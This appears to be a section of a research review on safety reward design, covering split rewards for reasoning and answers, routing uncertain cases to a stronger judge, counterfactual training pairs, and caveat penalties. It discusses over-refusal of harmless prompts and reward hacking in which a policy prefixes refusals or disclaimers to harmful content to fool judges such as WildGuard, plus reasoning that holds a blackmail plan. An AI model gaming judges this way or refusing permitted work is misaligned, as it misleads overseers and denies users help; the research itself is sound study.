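Many models now reason in writing before they answer, and a developer can score the two parts separately. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, did this to reduce over-refusal in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. They expected this practice to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones that only sound dangerous. If M is the highest harm score that OpenAI's moderation filter gives to a text, the two rewards are

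reward for the reasoning = min(M(reasoning), 0.3)

reward for the answer = 1 − M(answer)

The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive to make the reasoning more harmful than that. GRPO then calculates separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer. When Kim and Kumar instead applied the sum of both rewards to the whole text, the reasoning kept getting more harmful, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful.

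They combined the model's resistance to attacks and its compliance with harmless prompts into one score from 0 to 1. The model with separate rewards scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded only for its answers. Compliance here means not refusing, so a heavily hedged answer to a harmless question could count as a success. The answer reward also depends on a moderation filter, and Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI's filter tended to underrate harm.

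An unusual drawback of the method is that the reasoning may contain the harmful content that the answer withholds. In one example, the model works through a blackmail plan and then declines to help. A user who could read the reasoning would still get much of the plan, so the developer would have to hide the reasoning.

On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a general reward model's score and a refusal judgment from GPT-5-mini. Kim and Kumar give two grading prompts for refusals. One asks for a yes or no, and the other uses five levels:

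1. The reply answers directly and does not withhold anything.
2. The reply hedges, complies only in part, or declines the exact request but offers a useful safe alternative.
3. The reply clearly refuses and offers little or no substitute.
4. The reply refuses and cites a policy or safety rules.
5. The reply refuses more than necessary, scolds the user or ends the conversation.

They do not explain how the five levels enter the reward. If more than one level fits, the judge must choose the highest one that is clearly present. A reply that apologises, declines and then answers a harmless question in full would therefore probably be rated at least level 2, whereas a judge that counts any answer as compliance would not mark it down. This could matter for policies like the one Lee and colleagues trained against WildGuard. If that policy learned to refuse and then comply because the combination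 scored well on borderline prompts, penalising level 2 on those prompts would weaken the incentive.

However, the scale would measure harm poorly, because level 2 could include six finished chemtrail tweets, a vague paragraph about conspiracy theories, and a refusal with an offer to explain condensation trails. Only the tweets fulfil much of the request. Even on harmless prompts, a judge might mistake a useful warning for hedging and place a complete answer in level 2.

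### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A small judge model can score most replies and leave the doubtful ones to a larger judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, using an eight-billion-parameter reward model that compares two replies to the same prompt. For each pair, the model outputs a preference and an uncertainty value, which grows with the pair's distance from the model's training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judges the pair instead.

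On RewardBench, the small model chose the better reply in 87.3% of pairs. Accuracy rose to 91.6% when DeepSeek-R1 decided the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs, and to 89.1% when it decided the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Using DeepSeek-R1 for every pair gave 92.3%. The test took 107 seconds with the small model alone, 609 seconds with some pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1, and 1,113 seconds with DeepSeek-R1 for every pair.

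The gains on safety questions were smaller and less consistent. On RewardBench's safety pairs, accuracy rose from 89.4% to 90.0% with routing by uncertainty, but to 91.6% with random routing. On the safety pairs of a second benchmark, RM-Bench, routing by uncertainty did better, at 92.7% compared with 91.6% for random routing. It is therefore unclear how well the uncertainty value identifies errors about safety.

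Routing can't correct errors that the first judge makes with confidence, because those cases never reach the stronger judge. In the WildGuard runs, Lee and colleagues counted harmful replies as passed only if WildGuard had confidently accepted them, so forwarding replies with intermediate probabilities would have caught none of them. Their own version of routing had the same limit, because gpt-4o-mini judged only the replies for which Jev's confidence was low.

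Xu and colleagues measure uncertainty by distance from the training data, so their method could in principle forward a verdict on an unusual reply even when the judge is confident. But a reply that opens with a refusal would not be far from WildGuard's training data, which includes thousands of refusals.

Another result from RM-Bench suggests that misleading style often produces confident errors. Its hardest pairs test whether a model notices small differences in content when the style favours the worse reply. The small model was right on 44.9% of these, worse than guessing, and DeepSeek-R1 on 78.9%. Routing 44% of all the benchmark's pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on the hardest pairs to 65.3%, closing about 60% of the gap. The remaining gap came from pairs that the small model had kept because its uncertainty was low.

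A developer could reduce this problem by also forwarding a random sample of the replies that the first judge confidently accepts. That would correct only the errors in the sample, but it would show how common such errors are.

### Training examples that break the link

Retraining the judge could remove its weakness more directly. For a judge that gives refusals too much weight, the developer could take each harmful reply in the training data, add a copy with a refusal or disclaimer attached, and label both as harmful. If the developer did the same with harmless replies, labelling both versions as harmless, the added wording would no longer help predict the label. This would take little extra work, because the added wording doesn't change the correct label, so nobody has to label the copies. It would cover only the kinds of wording the developer thought to include, though, and a policy in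 training could still learn to use others.

No published experiment seems to have trained a harmlessness judge on pairs of this kind. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) came close with a guard classifier for users' prompts. Its training pairs matched harmful prompts with harmless ones that kept the topic and, where possible, the dangerous-sounding words, and changed only the user's purpose. A guard trained on such pairs can't succeed by flagging every mention of malware or chlorine gas. The same principle should apply to caveats in replies, but HaloGuard's pairs don't test it.

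*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) uses matched pairs to train small judges that score one reply at a time. The request stays the same, and a language model writes a second reply that deserves the opposite label. In the safety example, a refusal replaces a reply that gave illegal instructions. The two replies differ in wording as well as content, so a judge could tell them apart just by detecting the refusal. Training on many such pairs might strengthen the reliance on refusals that makes WildGuard easy to fool, unless the data also included harmful replies that begin with a refusal.

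Developers can also change the examples the policy learns from. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Kim and Kim split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock sentence, such as "I can't help with that request", and an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest after fine-tuning on both parts, and 71% after fine-tuning on the explanations alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

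Kim and Kim studied over-refusal, not hedged compliance, and used no reward. But a policy that rarely writes stock refusals would have fewer chances to be rewarded by a judge for putting one before harmful content. It might instead put a warning about legality before that content, since its training examples consist of such warnings.

### Why not penalise every caveat

A developer could subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever a reply contains a caveat. This would reduce hedging but do little to reduce harm. In the earlier worked example with a helpfulness reward, removing the judge's smaller error lowered the share of harmful replies by only about one percentage point, because the policy was still rewarded for complying openly. A penalty on caveats would not change that.

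Such a penalty could also make harmful replies harder to detect, because a policy that learned to leave out accurate warnings would remove a clue that helps some judges. Closing warnings, for example, made Llama Guard 4 stricter.

If every caveat were penalized, users would lose warnings they need. Suppose a helpfulness judge gives an answer about a painkiller 0.80 without a warning about alcohol and 0.88 with it. A penalty of 0.10 for any caveat would reduce the second score to 0.78, so the answer without the warning would score higher. A judge that checks only whether a caveat is present can't distinguish this warning from the disclaimer above the chemtrail tweets.

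A caveat can also help some readers but not others. Some of Mu and colleagues' annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. The rules for soft refusals therefore require the model to encourage the user to seek professional help, but count specific resources, such as phone numbers and links, against the reply. This avoids giving people a number they can't use, but also withholds it from people who could use it.

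A more selective reward would base the harm score only on what the reply enables the reader to do, and count the value of a warning in the helpfulness score. The helpfulness judge would then need to recognise which warnings a reader needs. Current judges may not do this reliably, since the six that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested agreed only slightly more than chance on whether regulated advice came with enough warnings.
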